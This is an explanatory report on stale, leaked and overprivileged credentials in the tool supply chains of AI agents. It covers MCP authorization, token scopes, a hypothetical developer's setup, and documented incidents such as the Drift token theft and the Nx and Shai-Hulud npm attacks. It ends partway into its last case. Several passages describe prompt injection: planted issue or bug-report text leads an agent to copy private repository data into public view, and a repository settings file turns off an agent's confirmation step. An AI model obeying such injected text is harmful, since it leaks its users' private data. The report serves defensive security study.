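# Stale and overprivileged machine credentials in the tool supply chains of AI agents

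## Machine identities, credentials and the tools an AI agent depends on

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file, querying a database or opening a pull request, and carries them out through tools. Most useful tools hold private data or can change something important, so they require authentication, and the agent needs keys, tokens or passwords to use them. Some of these credentials keep working long after anyone needs them, and others permit far more than the job requires. Ordinary scripts and servers have long had both problems. Agents add another risk because their tools come through packages, plugins and hosted services that outside parties write and run. An attacker who compromises one of those parties may also get the agent's credentials.

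### Identities and credentials

A non-human identity (NHI) is an identity that software uses, such as a service account, an OAuth application or an agent. The software proves that identity with a credential, which may be an API key, token, password, certificate or private key. Everyday usage blurs the two. *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025) is a note on a list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks security risks. The note counts service accounts, API keys and OAuth apps as non-human identities, but an API key is a credential, and one service account may hold several.

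The difference between a key and its account matters when someone tries to clean up old credentials. Deleting a key leaves the account in place, and whoever controls the account can make another key. In *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, a study for the identity company Okta, Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) point out that deleting the account often invalidates every token made under it and breaks whatever relied on those tokens. This gives administrators a reason to leave old accounts alone.

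Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, divide the identities more finely into the model (the trained weights), the agent (a model with a particular prompt and set of tools), the workload (one running process) and the delegated identity (authority that a person or organisation has lent). They note that an agent's credentials come from outside it, and that people can revoke, rotate or share them. Nothing ties a key to one agent, so if two agents use the same key, the service receiving it may be unable to tell them apart.

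### Keys, tokens and scopes

In the oldest arrangement, a program has a service account, which is an account made for software, and sends the account's username and password with every request. An API key replaces the username and password with one long random string. A key can often have its own permissions and expiry date, and an administrator can revoke it without changing the account. A personal access token is a similar string that lets a program act on behalf of the person who created it.

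Winterford and colleagues read the published plugin definitions for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, to see how it logs in to other companies' products. Three quarters of the plugins supported API keys, 20% supported passwords and 5% supported OAuth. The count covers only one product in mid-2025, before many vendors had built anything for agents, but one might have hoped that connections to security software would use safer login methods.

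OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorise an application without handing over a password. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes a user asking a desktop assistant to fetch a document from a company file store. The assistant's first request carries no access token, so the file store refuses it and directs the assistant to an authorization server, which issues tokens for that store. The user signs in there and approves. The server then issues a token, and the assistant repeats its request with the token attached.

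Access tokens usually expire soon. To avoid asking the user again, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token. The application exchanges this for new access tokens and never sends it to the file store. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) expects agents to rely on refresh tokens because their tasks continue long after the user has left. The permission behind a one-hour access token can therefore last for months.

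API keys and ordinary OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, from any machine. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that a thief's requests with such a token look legitimate to the service. Some newer designs bind a token to one client.

The token's scope determines which actions its holder can take and on which resources. A narrow scope might permit only reading the issues in one repository, while a broad scope might permit everything the user can do.

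### One tool call, hop by hop

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol through which AI applications call external tools. Programs called MCP servers provide the tools, and the AI application, or host, opens a connection to each server it uses. A server can be local, running on the user's own machine, or remote, running on somebody else's. Remote servers typically serve many clients, according to the MCP documentation.

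Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review a pull request on GitHub. The request passes through four hops. The table is based on Anthropic's account and storage documentation and the instructions GitHub (2026) publishes with its MCP server.

| Hop | Credential | Issuer | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User to Claude Code | Account login in a browser, or company single sign-on | Anthropic or the employer | With the user; Claude Code keeps the resulting token |
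| 2. Claude Code to the model provider | The token from that login, or an API key | Anthropic | Keychain on macOS; a file in the user's home directory on Linux and Windows; sometimes an environment variable |
| 3. Claude Code to the MCP server | Local server: none. Remote server: OAuth access token or personal access token | GitHub | Host's credential store or configuration file |
| 4. MCP server to GitHub | Local server: personal access token | GitHub | Environment of the server process, often filled from a configuration file |

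At hop two, an API key that a developer set for a forgotten experiment can remain in use. If the environment contains an API key, Claude Code uses it instead of the user's subscription login. In interactive sessions it prompts the user once and saves the answer, while in unattended runs it always uses the key. Teams that reach the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock use that provider's credentials instead.

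Local and remote servers differ at hop three. The host starts a local server as a process on the same machine, so there is no login between them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) advises such servers to take credentials from their environment, and the credential that the host supplies is meant for hop four. Authorization is optional for remote servers too, but a host that follows the OAuth rules sends every request with an access token that works only for that server. A personal access token isn't restricted this way, so the same string that the host sends to GitHub's remote server also works directly against GitHub.

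GitHub (2025) added OAuth to its remote server, with short-lived credentials that renew automatically, and describes it as safer than personal access tokens. The OAuth option works only in host applications whose makers have registered an app with GitHub. Anthropic's guide to connecting Claude Code still told users to create a personal access token and paste it into a header.

When different companies run the MCP server and the final service, hop four needs a separate token from the final service. The protocol forbids the server to pass along the token it received at hop three, but how it should get the second token is less settled. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, found that this step often relied on custom code.

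Many of these credentials end up in a few files. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that, in a check on Linux, Claude Code's credentials file held unencrypted access tokens for several remote servers, protected only by file permissions. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) examined 14 AI tools and found that a single MCP configuration file commonly holds the tokens for many services. GitHub recommends keeping its access token in an environment variable, but notes that some hosts, including Windsurf, accept only a token written into the configuration file. Running the server in a container adds little protection, because anyone allowed to inspect the container's settings can read the token.

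Scopes are harder to keep narrow than the definition suggests. GitHub's server documentation lists the same scope, `repo`, for reading a build log and for starting a build. If an agent that only reads logs uses one of GitHub's older "classic" tokens, that token can therefore also start builds. The server's read-only mode removes the agent's write tools but doesn't reduce the token's permissions.

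The type of token also affects which tools the server shows the agent. With a classic token, according to GitHub (2026), the server hides tools that the token's scopes do not cover. With a newer fine-grained token, it shows every tool, and GitHub rejects calls the token does not permit. With OAuth, it can request more scopes when a task needs them. Under the MCP rules, these scopes accumulate because the host requests the old ones along with the new. Claude Code lets an administrator fix the list of scopes in advance. Without such a limit, the agent's access can be very broad. In the remote servers that Winterford and colleagues assessed, the agent got the same access as the user who authorised it.

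### The tool supply chain

The agent tool supply chain consists of the packages, plugins, skills, tool servers, registries, build systems and hosted connectors through which an agent gets its tools. Some of these hold their own credentials, and others receive the user's.

Many local MCP servers are packages from npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The packages come without credentials, which the host provides at startup. In one of Anthropic's examples, a single command fetches a server for the database service Airtable, runs it and gives it the user's Airtable key. Plugins, which bundle several extensions, can include MCP servers that start automatically when the user enables the plugin and have access to the same environment variables as servers the user set up by hand. Skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.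 They need no credentials of their own, but their scripts run with whatever access the agent has.

Remote tool servers and hosted connectors store credentials for their customers. To connect Security Copilot to another product, an administrator uploads a password, an API key or an OAuth client secret, and Microsoft keeps it on its own servers. Deleting the configuration file on a laptop does not remove these stored copies.

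Package registries and build systems are further up the supply chain. Anyone who holds a registry account, or a publishing token for it, can release a new version of a package to everyone who installs it. Build systems often store those publishing tokens along with keys to cloud accounts. A team that runs an agent inside the build system, where nobody can log in through a browser, also adds a credential for the model provider. Anthropic offers a long-lived OAuth token for this use.

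### Five conditions that people confuse

| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Still works although the need, task, owner or supplier relationship behind it has ended | A team dropped a ticketing tool in March, and the tool's token still opens the tracker in June |
| Long-lived | Has no expiry or a distant one, needed or not | A nightly sales report uses a key with no end date |
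| Orphaned | No person or team answers for it | A sync job runs on a service account that never had an owner |
| Leaked | Someone who should not have it can read it | A developer commits a token to a public repository |
| Overprivileged | Permits more than its task requires | An agent that summarises issues can also delete repositories |

A credential can have any one of these faults without the others. If the key behind the sales report has an owner, is kept secret and gives access only to the sales figures, its only fault is that it is long-lived. A one-hour token whose task finishes in ten minutes is stale for the remaining fifty, even though it is short-lived. If a build log prints that token, it has leaked, but it may still have an owner and narrow permissions. If an administrator lends a new agent her own hour-old, full-access token, the credential is overprivileged even though it is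 new, in use and secret.

The terms "stale" and "orphaned" are the easiest to mix up, because a credential usually becomes both when its owner leaves. But the sync job's account is orphaned and still used daily, while the token from the abandoned ticketing tool is stale even if the person who created it still works at the company. Okta's *What are non-human identities?* recommends a designated owner for every machine identity. Assigning an owner would fix the sync job's problem, but the ticketing token would still work.

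Real cases tend to combine several faults. According to an article that a security vendor contributed to The Hacker News, Microsoft's AI staff accidentally exposed an access token in a public GitHub repository. The token stayed active for more than two years and gave access to 38 terabytes of internal data. It was almost certainly overprivileged, as well as leaked and long-lived. An expiry date would have shortened the exposure but would not have limited the data the token could reach.

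### What agents change

Specialists disagree about whether agents need a new kind of identity. Otsuka and colleagues argue that designers must start from first principles, because an agent can behave differently on identical inputs and a credential that proves its identity cannot guarantee its behavior. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an agent is one more running program that needs an identifier and credentials, and the standards for both already exist. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted a draft built on that view, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). The second view fits leftover and overly broad credentials better, because the token at hop four is the same string that a shell script would present, and an administrator revokes it in the same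 way.

Agents differ from other software that holds tokens, though, because they decide what to do while they run, as South stresses. A backup script makes the same calls every night, so its author can list the permissions it needs. An agent told to fix a failing build might read a log, edit a file or change the build configuration, so whoever grants the scope has to guess beforehand which permissions it will need. The user's consent doesn't help much. Dissanayaka observes that OAuth records approval once, while the agent may still be acting on it hundreds of calls later.

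Agents also read text written by strangers, such as web pages, emails and pull request comments. Any of it may contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The agent may then use a valid credential for the attacker's purposes, so the attacker doesn't need to steal it.

Agents also start other programs. A coding agent launches local MCP servers, installs packages and runs test scripts, often several in a single task. By default, each new process inherits the environment variables of the process that started it, including any credentials they contain. Unless the host removes those credentials first, a test script can read a key that the user set for an unrelated purpose.

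## How a leftover or overly broad credential leads to misuse

Suppose a developer, Maya, uses a coding agent on her work laptop to fix failing builds in one repository, the company's web shop. The agent has a GitHub personal access token that Maya created with no expiry date and with access to all forty of the company's repositories. Its environment also contains a cloud key from a database trial that ended in the spring. The agent posts to the team's chat through a shared MCP server and reads customers' bug reports through a connector hosted by an outside supplier. An attacker can exploit this setup in at least four ways, two of which don't involve stealing a credential.

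### A compromised package on the same machine

A build fails because a library is out of date, so the agent installs the newer version. An attacker has taken over the library's registry account and added a script to that version. The package manager runs the script during installation, under Maya's user account. The script reads the environment variables it inherited and the files where command-line tools keep their logins, then sends everything it finds to the attacker. The attacker then uses the stolen GitHub token on another machine, and GitHub accepts it.

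The laptop let any program running as Maya read Maya's secrets, and GitHub did not check which machine sent the token. The model's judgment did not contribute to the misuse, and Maya could have run the same installation by hand.

OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an advisory on malicious versions of the TanStack JavaScript packages, reports that a script in those packages collected cloud credentials, npm and GitHub tokens, Kubernetes service-account tokens and SSH keys. The script also looked up which packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malicious code.

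Skills can deliver the same kind of code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a malicious skill that collected credentials from developers' machines. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of learning about it, but copies users had already made remained.

The leftover cloud key gives the attacker access that the agent didn't need. Maya is also unlikely to notice someone using it, because she no longer looks at that account. When the company replaces its credentials after the attack, people will list the ones they remember and may miss this one. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the company missed a single credential, which an intruder then used to copy its repositories. Grafana Labs doesn't say that the credential was out of use, but a forgotten one is surely easier to miss.

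An old tool configuration can also give a credential to an attacker. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) includes the case of an attacker who claims a tool server's package name after its maintainer has abandoned it. If an agent is still configured to start that server, the host gives the new owner's code whatever key the old server used.

The broader a credential's scope, the more an attacker gains by stealing it. Maya's token gives the attacker access to thirty-nine repositories that the agent never needed. With a read-only token for the web shop, the attacker could have read the shop's code but not changed it.

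### Injected text and the confused deputy

An attacker who can't run code on the laptop can still file a bug report containing instructions to copy files from one of the company's private repositories into a public one. When Maya asks the agent to fix the build, the agent reads the report while looking for the cause, and the model follows the instructions as if they came from Maya. The agent then calls GitHub with its own token, and GitHub carries out the request because the token is valid and covers both repositories.

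This is a case of the confused deputy, a privileged program that someone tricks into acting on their behalf. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) applies it to frameworks for building agents.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents differ from older programs that act on a user's behalf because their decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, their authority passes through a chain of people and programs, and hostile requests arrive inside ordinary content. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent hands the job to a finance sub-agent but fails to pass on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can authenticate the caller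 but cannot detect that the instruction came from an email.

Researchers define the confused deputy in two ways, and the difference affects the remedy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) calls an agent a confused deputy if it uses its own permission to access a resource for a user who lacks that permission. For example, an employee without access to the salary database asks an agent for everyone's pay, and the agent looks it up with its own administrator rights. Checking each request against the employee's permissions would prevent this.

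The same check would not help Maya, because she is allowed to read every repository herself. Her case better fits the definition in *Silent Egress* (2026), which argues that in the traditional confused deputy problem it is unclear which party the deputy serves, while with an injected agent it is unclear what the user intended. An agent with exactly its user's permissions can therefore still be a confused deputy. To contain the bug report's instructions, Maya would have to give the agent less access than she has.

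Excess scope therefore causes most of the damage on this route. If the agent's token had covered only the web shop, the injected text might still have led the agent to damage the shop's code, but the agent could not have reached the private repository. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, says that broad permissions and long-lived permissions both make the problem worse. A short lifetime offers little protection here, though, because a working agent normally has a valid token when it reads the injected text.

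Stale credentials still add to the risk, because each forgotten connection is one more the agent can use. If the old cloud key still works, the bug report could just as easily contain an instruction to export the data from the spring trial.

### A tool server that treats all callers alike

An administrator set up the team's chat server by logging in to the chat service once. The server keeps the resulting token and uses it for every tool call, no matter which team member's agent makes the call. When a contractor's script sends a call to the same network address, the server uses the administrator's token for that call too, so the script can read private channels. The chat service has already approved the server, so it receives what looks like a normal request.

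*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. The server is the deputy, and the definition based on *R* fits because the server is allowed to read the private channels and the contractor is not. Huang and colleagues do not blame the MCP specification, which leaves each server's developer to decide how far one authorisation extends.

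To measure the problem, the researchers collected the source code of 6,137 MCP servers from two public datasets. About 60% were in JavaScript or TypeScript and the rest in Python. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, follows the code from the start of a tool call to sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a file, and looks for an authorisation check that applies to the current call. When the code analysis was inconclusive, they ran the server on their own machines, called the tool and recorded whether the call succeeded. In their accuracy tests, the authorisation analysis found 90 to 92% of the true cases, with a false positive rate below 5%.

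They classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. These fall into three overlapping groups:

| Fault | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorisation check at all | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused for later calls | 242 |
| Checks at run time that rely on shared memory or cover only some calls | 1,639 |

About 35% of the classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer, although the more popular group was small. The researchers separately examined 87 popular MCP projects and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

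Of the servers counted in the 46.4%, only the 242 in the middle row clearly match the chat server case. Servers with no check at all don't confuse one caller with another, because they never identify callers. The denominator is also uncertain. The paper's breakdown counts 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 of the 6,137 in neither group. Excluding those 737 raises the insecure share to 53%.

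The study also covers published code, not running deployments. An attacker must first reach a server that somebody has already authorised, and many local servers take calls only from the host application that started them. The researchers tested such servers through a proxy, which gave them access that an outsider might not have on Maya's laptop. The study supports the claim that about half of these servers would not stop a second caller, but it can't show how many of them a second caller could reach.

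Huang and colleagues suggested tying each token to a session that begins with the opening handshake of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP has since removed both sessions and the handshake, according to its *Key Changes*, and every request now carries the client's identity instead. The client fills in this identity field itself, so a server that relies on the field alone has not verified who is calling.

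A leftover login keeps this route open longer. The chat server can keep the administrator's token after she has changed teams, and even after everyone has stopped using the server. Excess scope is almost unavoidable, because a shared credential must cover the caller that needs the most access, and all the others get the same access. Huang and colleagues found servers for Slack and for AWS cost data that logged in once with high-privilege credentials and used them for every call.

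### A breach at a supplier

When Maya connected the agent to the bug tracker, she approved the supplier's application in her browser. The tracker issued a refresh token, and the supplier stored it alongside its other customers' tokens. An attacker breaks into the supplier and copies all the tokens. The tracker accepts Maya's token from the attacker because it belongs to an application she approved. Some services also require the application's own secret before they renew a token, but the supplier stores that too.

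Nothing happens on the company's own machines, so its staff have little to detect. They depend on a warning from the supplier, which may not be specific. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets stored on its platform and advised affected users to rotate their credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that this does not establish that the intruder took or used every secret. Customers still had to replace their credentials without knowing whether they had been taken or used.

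Staleness probably matters more here than on any other route. Suppose the company dropped the connector in June and Maya deleted it from the agent's configuration. The tracker still accepts the supplier's copy of the token, and the supplier may not think to warn a former customer. Otsuka and colleagues note that services typically have no direct channel back to a token's issuer, so they keep accepting the token after it is no longer needed.

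The connector only needed to read bug reports from the web shop. But if Maya's approval covered everything she could see in the tracker, the attacker can also read reports of security flaws that the company hasn't fixed.

### Four failure classes

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026), which proposes a new way for agents to log in, examines five incidents and identifies four recurring failures. The examples in the right-hand column apply these failures to Maya's agent.

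| Failure class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | The agent, the programs it starts and other code on the machine can read the credential, which then works from anywhere | The install script reads the GitHub token, and the attacker uses it elsewhere |
| Controls inside the agent | The safeguard runs in the same process that it is supposed to restrain | The agent asks before it publishes anything, but a settings file in the repository switches the question off |
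| Over-broad scope | The credential permits far more than the task requires and lasts far longer | The task needs one repository, and the token covers forty with no end date |
| Missing attribution | The service cannot tell the agent's actions from the person's, and nothing links an action to whoever authorised it | GitHub's log shows Maya's name beside everything the agent did |

Missing attribution makes the damage from an attack harder to find, although it doesn't give the attacker access. When the company goes through GitHub's log afterward, it finds Maya's own work, the agent's normal work and the actions that the bug report caused all listed under her account.

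Ganesan chose the incidents to illustrate different mechanisms, so the classes don't show how common each failure is. The over-broad scope class also combines excess scope with a long lifetime, which need separate fixes.

Ganesan considers attackers who control the text an agent reads, other code on its machine, the network and servers it contacts, or the cloud image it runs on. Someone who breaches a supplier and copies its token store fits none of these categories, although the stolen tokens are still bearer secrets.

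*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) includes a threat that Ganesan's classes do not separate out: injected text may cause an agent to request a broader scope than it started with. This matters for host applications that ask for more permissions as a task goes on. A narrow token offers less protection if the user habitually approves the agent's requests for a wider one.

### What a shorter lifetime changes

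Security teams often respond to these problems by replacing keys more frequently. If the company replaces a key every *T* days, and the key is equally likely to leak at any moment in that period, an average of *T*/2 days remain before the next replacement. A leaked 90-day key therefore has 45 days left on average, 2,160 times as long as the 30 minutes left on a one-hour token.

The formula assumes that someone replaces the key, but nobody does this for the key from the spring database trial. If that key leaks, it will work until someone happens to delete it.

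Even for keys that the company replaces on time, the risk doesn't fall by a factor of 2,160, because the credential only has to work when the attacker uses it, and many attackers move quickly. If the attacker first tries the credential after a delay *d* shorter than *T*, the chance that it still works is 1 − *d*/*T*.

| Delay before first use | 90-day key still works | One-hour token still works |
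|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 17 minutes | Over 99.9% | 72% |
| 1 day | 99% | 0% |
| 30 days | 67% | 0% |

In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, an experiment by the vendor Entro Security, researchers leaked AWS credentials on purpose, and the average time before someone first tried to use one was 17 minutes. A researcher writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center also posted AWS keys on GitHub and got the first alerts within minutes, but almost all the attempts came from a single company, so some of this early activity may be harmless. A malicious install script can act even faster, using a token as soon as it reads it.

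Short lifetimes work best when an attacker obtains credentials long after they were stored. If an attacker finds a month-old backup of the supplier's database, the one-hour tokens in it have expired, but two thirds of the 90-day keys still work. Any refresh tokens may also still work.

Half an hour is often enough to do serious harm. According to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, researchers at the security company Sysdig watched an intruder go from exposed credentials to full control of a company's cloud environment in eight minutes. An attacker who starts after 17 minutes and needs another eight would succeed with 58% of one-hour tokens. The 17-minute and eight-minute figures come from different settings, so the 58% is only an illustration, but it is far higher than one in 2,160. In the TanStack attack, the intruder took a publishing token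 from a build machine's memory, and OSV records 84 malicious package versions published in about six minutes.

Software can also make requests faster than a person. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates how many unauthorised operations an agent can perform after someone revokes its access, if the credential works until it expires, by multiplying the agent's speed by the credential's lifetime. In one minute, a person making one request a second can make 60, while an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000. Parakhin tested this only in simulation, where the result follows directly from the formula.

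Both Parakhin and South also suggest limiting how many times a credential can be used. A credential that works 50 times permits at most 50 unauthorised operations, however fast they happen. But one operation is enough to delete a repository, so a limit on uses is a poor substitute for a narrow scope.

Expiry also fails if the attacker can get another token. When injected text controls Maya's agent, the agent renews its own access as usual, so the attacker does not need the old token. Build systems have the same weakness. Many now request a short-lived token for each release instead of storing a publishing key, but InfoQ (2026) reports developers' warnings that a compromised workflow can still create new publishing credentials for every package tied to its repository.

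An attacker's actions can have effects that outlast the token used to carry them out. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have created another token or started a lasting job by the time someone revokes it. If Maya's agent had a one-hour token with administrator rights over the web shop, a thief could use it to add a new access key to the repository. The token would expire within the hour, but the thief could still use the new key a week later.

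## Which credentials were abused in documented incidents

Maya's company is invented, but public reports describe real attacks that followed some of the same routes. In August 2025 an intruder used tokens stolen from the software company Salesloft to copy its customers' data. The same month, an attacker spread malicious code through Nx, a popular build tool. In 2025 and 2026 a worm called Shai-Hulud copied itself from one JavaScript package to another. Researchers also demonstrated two attacks in which text planted on GitHub made AI agents leak private data or keys, though neither had reported victims.

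People often blame such breaches on an old credential that somebody forgot to remove. These five cases can partly test that explanation, because for most of the credentials we can tell whether anyone still needed them.

### Salesloft Drift: tokens stolen from a supplier

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support tickets, and Drift stored OAuth tokens for these connections.

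The break-in began months before anyone misused those tokens. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the intruder had used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, or why the OAuth tokens were in that cloud environment. Mandiant's closing summary doesn't say how old the GitHub tokens were or what they were created for.

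*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the misuse from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder exported large amounts of Salesforce data and searched it for more credentials, including AWS keys and passwords. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruder had also stolen refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens alone would not have stopped the theft.

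Cloudflare (2025), which runs a large internet network, published an unusually detailed account of its case. The company used Drift to let website visitors contact it. On 12 August the intruder used the stolen credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, then explored the account over the next few days. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the copying.

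Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days after Cloudflare's data was stolen. They notified Cloudflare three days later. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

In the stolen text, Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens that customers had included in support requests. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

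Cloudflare has not published the scope of its Drift token, but the intruder could count its accounts, contacts and users and export every support case. A chat agent that passes on enquiries should not need that much access, so the token was probably overprivileged. The intruder got much less from the separate Drift Email connection. Larsen and colleagues report that its tokens opened only the mailboxes that customers had specifically connected. Elastic, a search software company, found one exposed mailbox, but its Salesforce data was unaffected.

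At least one of the stolen tokens seems to have been stale. In *Salesloft Drift Incident*, the security company SpyCloud describes itself as a former Salesloft and Drift customer, yet a Drift token still connected to its Salesforce account at the time of the attack. SpyCloud doesn't say when it stopped being a customer, so it might have left because of the attack, but it seems more likely that the token stayed active after the contract ended.

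Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) describes two companies that avoided this. Secureworks shut down Drift and all its integrations in April 2025, and the intruder did not reach its Salesforce data. Sophos still used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, so there was no such token to steal. Even so, Sophos found that a third party's affected system had held limited support data on 20 of its customers, an exposure it could not have prevented by cleaning up its own tokens.

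### The GitHub MCP demonstration: a working token and a planted issue

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) showed how to get private data out of GitHub without stealing a token, which the attacker in the Drift case had needed to do. The security company set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's MCP server. It planted instructions in an issue in the public repository.

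A researcher then acted as the user and asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions to read the private repositories, and published what it found in a pull request on the public repository. The leaked details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

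The credential worked as the user had configured it. Ganesan identifies the root cause as a single token that covered every repository the user could access. Invariant Labs advised users to give an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and offered a rule, enforced by its own product, that limits an agent to one repository per session. Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server.

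In August 2025 GitHub added a safeguard that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, which can stop a prompt-injected agent from posting a key in a public comment. It would have done little against this demonstration, because a salary doesn't have the recognizable format of an API key.

### Nx: one publishing token, then thousands of other credentials

On 26 August 2025, while the Drift investigation was under way, someone published malicious versions of Nx to npm. Nx has about six million installs a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the Nx team's account of how the attacker got the publishing token.

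In the Nx incident, the attacker opened a pull request with a command in its title, and an automated workflow that checked pull request titles ran the command. The workflow's GitHub token could write to the repository, although checking a title requires no such permission. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023, but Nx's repository was older and kept the previous setting. The attacker used the write permission to start Nx's publishing workflow on an altered branch and copied the npm token from that workflow.

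Nx routinely used that npm token to publish its releases. The Nx team does not give the token's age, but the security company Socket describes tokens of this kind as long-lived, in contrast to npm's Trusted Publishers, which issues a temporary credential for each release. Trusted Publishers launched on 31 July, 26 days before the attack. Nx switched to it within a day of the attack.

The malicious versions stayed on npm for four hours. Nx removed the stolen token, and npm then took down the packages and revoked all of Nx's tokens. The attacker could then no longer publish, but the malware had already collected credentials from the people who had installed it. It uploaded them to new public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

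The most widely repeated figures, 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, come from GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans code for leaked secrets. The 2,349 credentials are distinct secrets. The 1,079 "machines" are public repositories in which GitGuardian found at least one secret, although its summary calls them developer systems and Ganesan calls them machines. Some victims ran the malware more than once and ended up with several repositories, so 1,079 may overstate the number of machines in GitGuardian's sample. The whole attack was larger, with secrets leaked from more than 1,700 users according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*.

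About half of the 2,349 secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them. Wiz, a cloud security company, followed the leaked GitHub tokens over several days:

| Time of check | GitHub tokens still valid |
|---|---|
| Morning of 28 August, over 24 hours after GitHub took down the leaked files | Almost 90% |
| Evening of 29 August | Almost 80% |
| Evening of 30 August, after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk | About 5% |

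On 28 August, someone with the stolen GitHub tokens used the delay to start making victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. On 31 August, after GitHub's bulk revocation, two compromised accounts published more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most had not known that the attack affected them.

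The attack drew attention because the malware also used AI. It started any Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line tool it found and told it to list files that might hold secrets. This contributed little, and ordinary code that read environment variables and saved logins caused most of the damage. GitGuardian found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the list, partly because some models refused. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the 20,000 files collected this way.

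Neither company reports how many of the stolen credentials their owners still needed. The leaked GitHub tokens must have been valid, since the malware used the victim's GitHub login to create the public repository. But a developer may stay logged in to a tool for months after last using it, so a valid token may not have been one its owner still needed.

### Shai-Hulud and its successors

The Nx attacker stole one project's publishing token, used it to spread malware and collected more tokens from the victims. The Shai-Hulud worm automated that cycle. It stole npm and GitHub tokens from developers and republished itself in the packages they maintained, so each new victim could infect others. Ganesan dates the worm to 2025 and 2026 and attributes its spread to long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. Socket reported 834 compromised packages in one later wave.

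The TanStack malware of 2026 spread in the same way. The attacker finished publishing within minutes, so even a short-lived token would have been enough to start the spread.

Attackers compromised another widely used npm package, Axios, in late March 2026. Adventures in Nodeland argues in its discussion of the attack that trusted publishing can confirm who released a package but not whether that person meant to.

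It is harder to say whether the tokens that Shai-Hulud stole were stale, because the worm could use a token equally well whether the package was actively maintained or long abandoned. npm's public release dates would allow a rough check. If a package had no legitimate release in the three years before the worm's version appeared, its publishing token was probably stale.

### Comment and Control: the agent's own keys

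The last case also involves planted text, but in build systems, where an agent may run unattended. On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he called Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University showed that it worked against three companies' agents that run in GitHub's build system.

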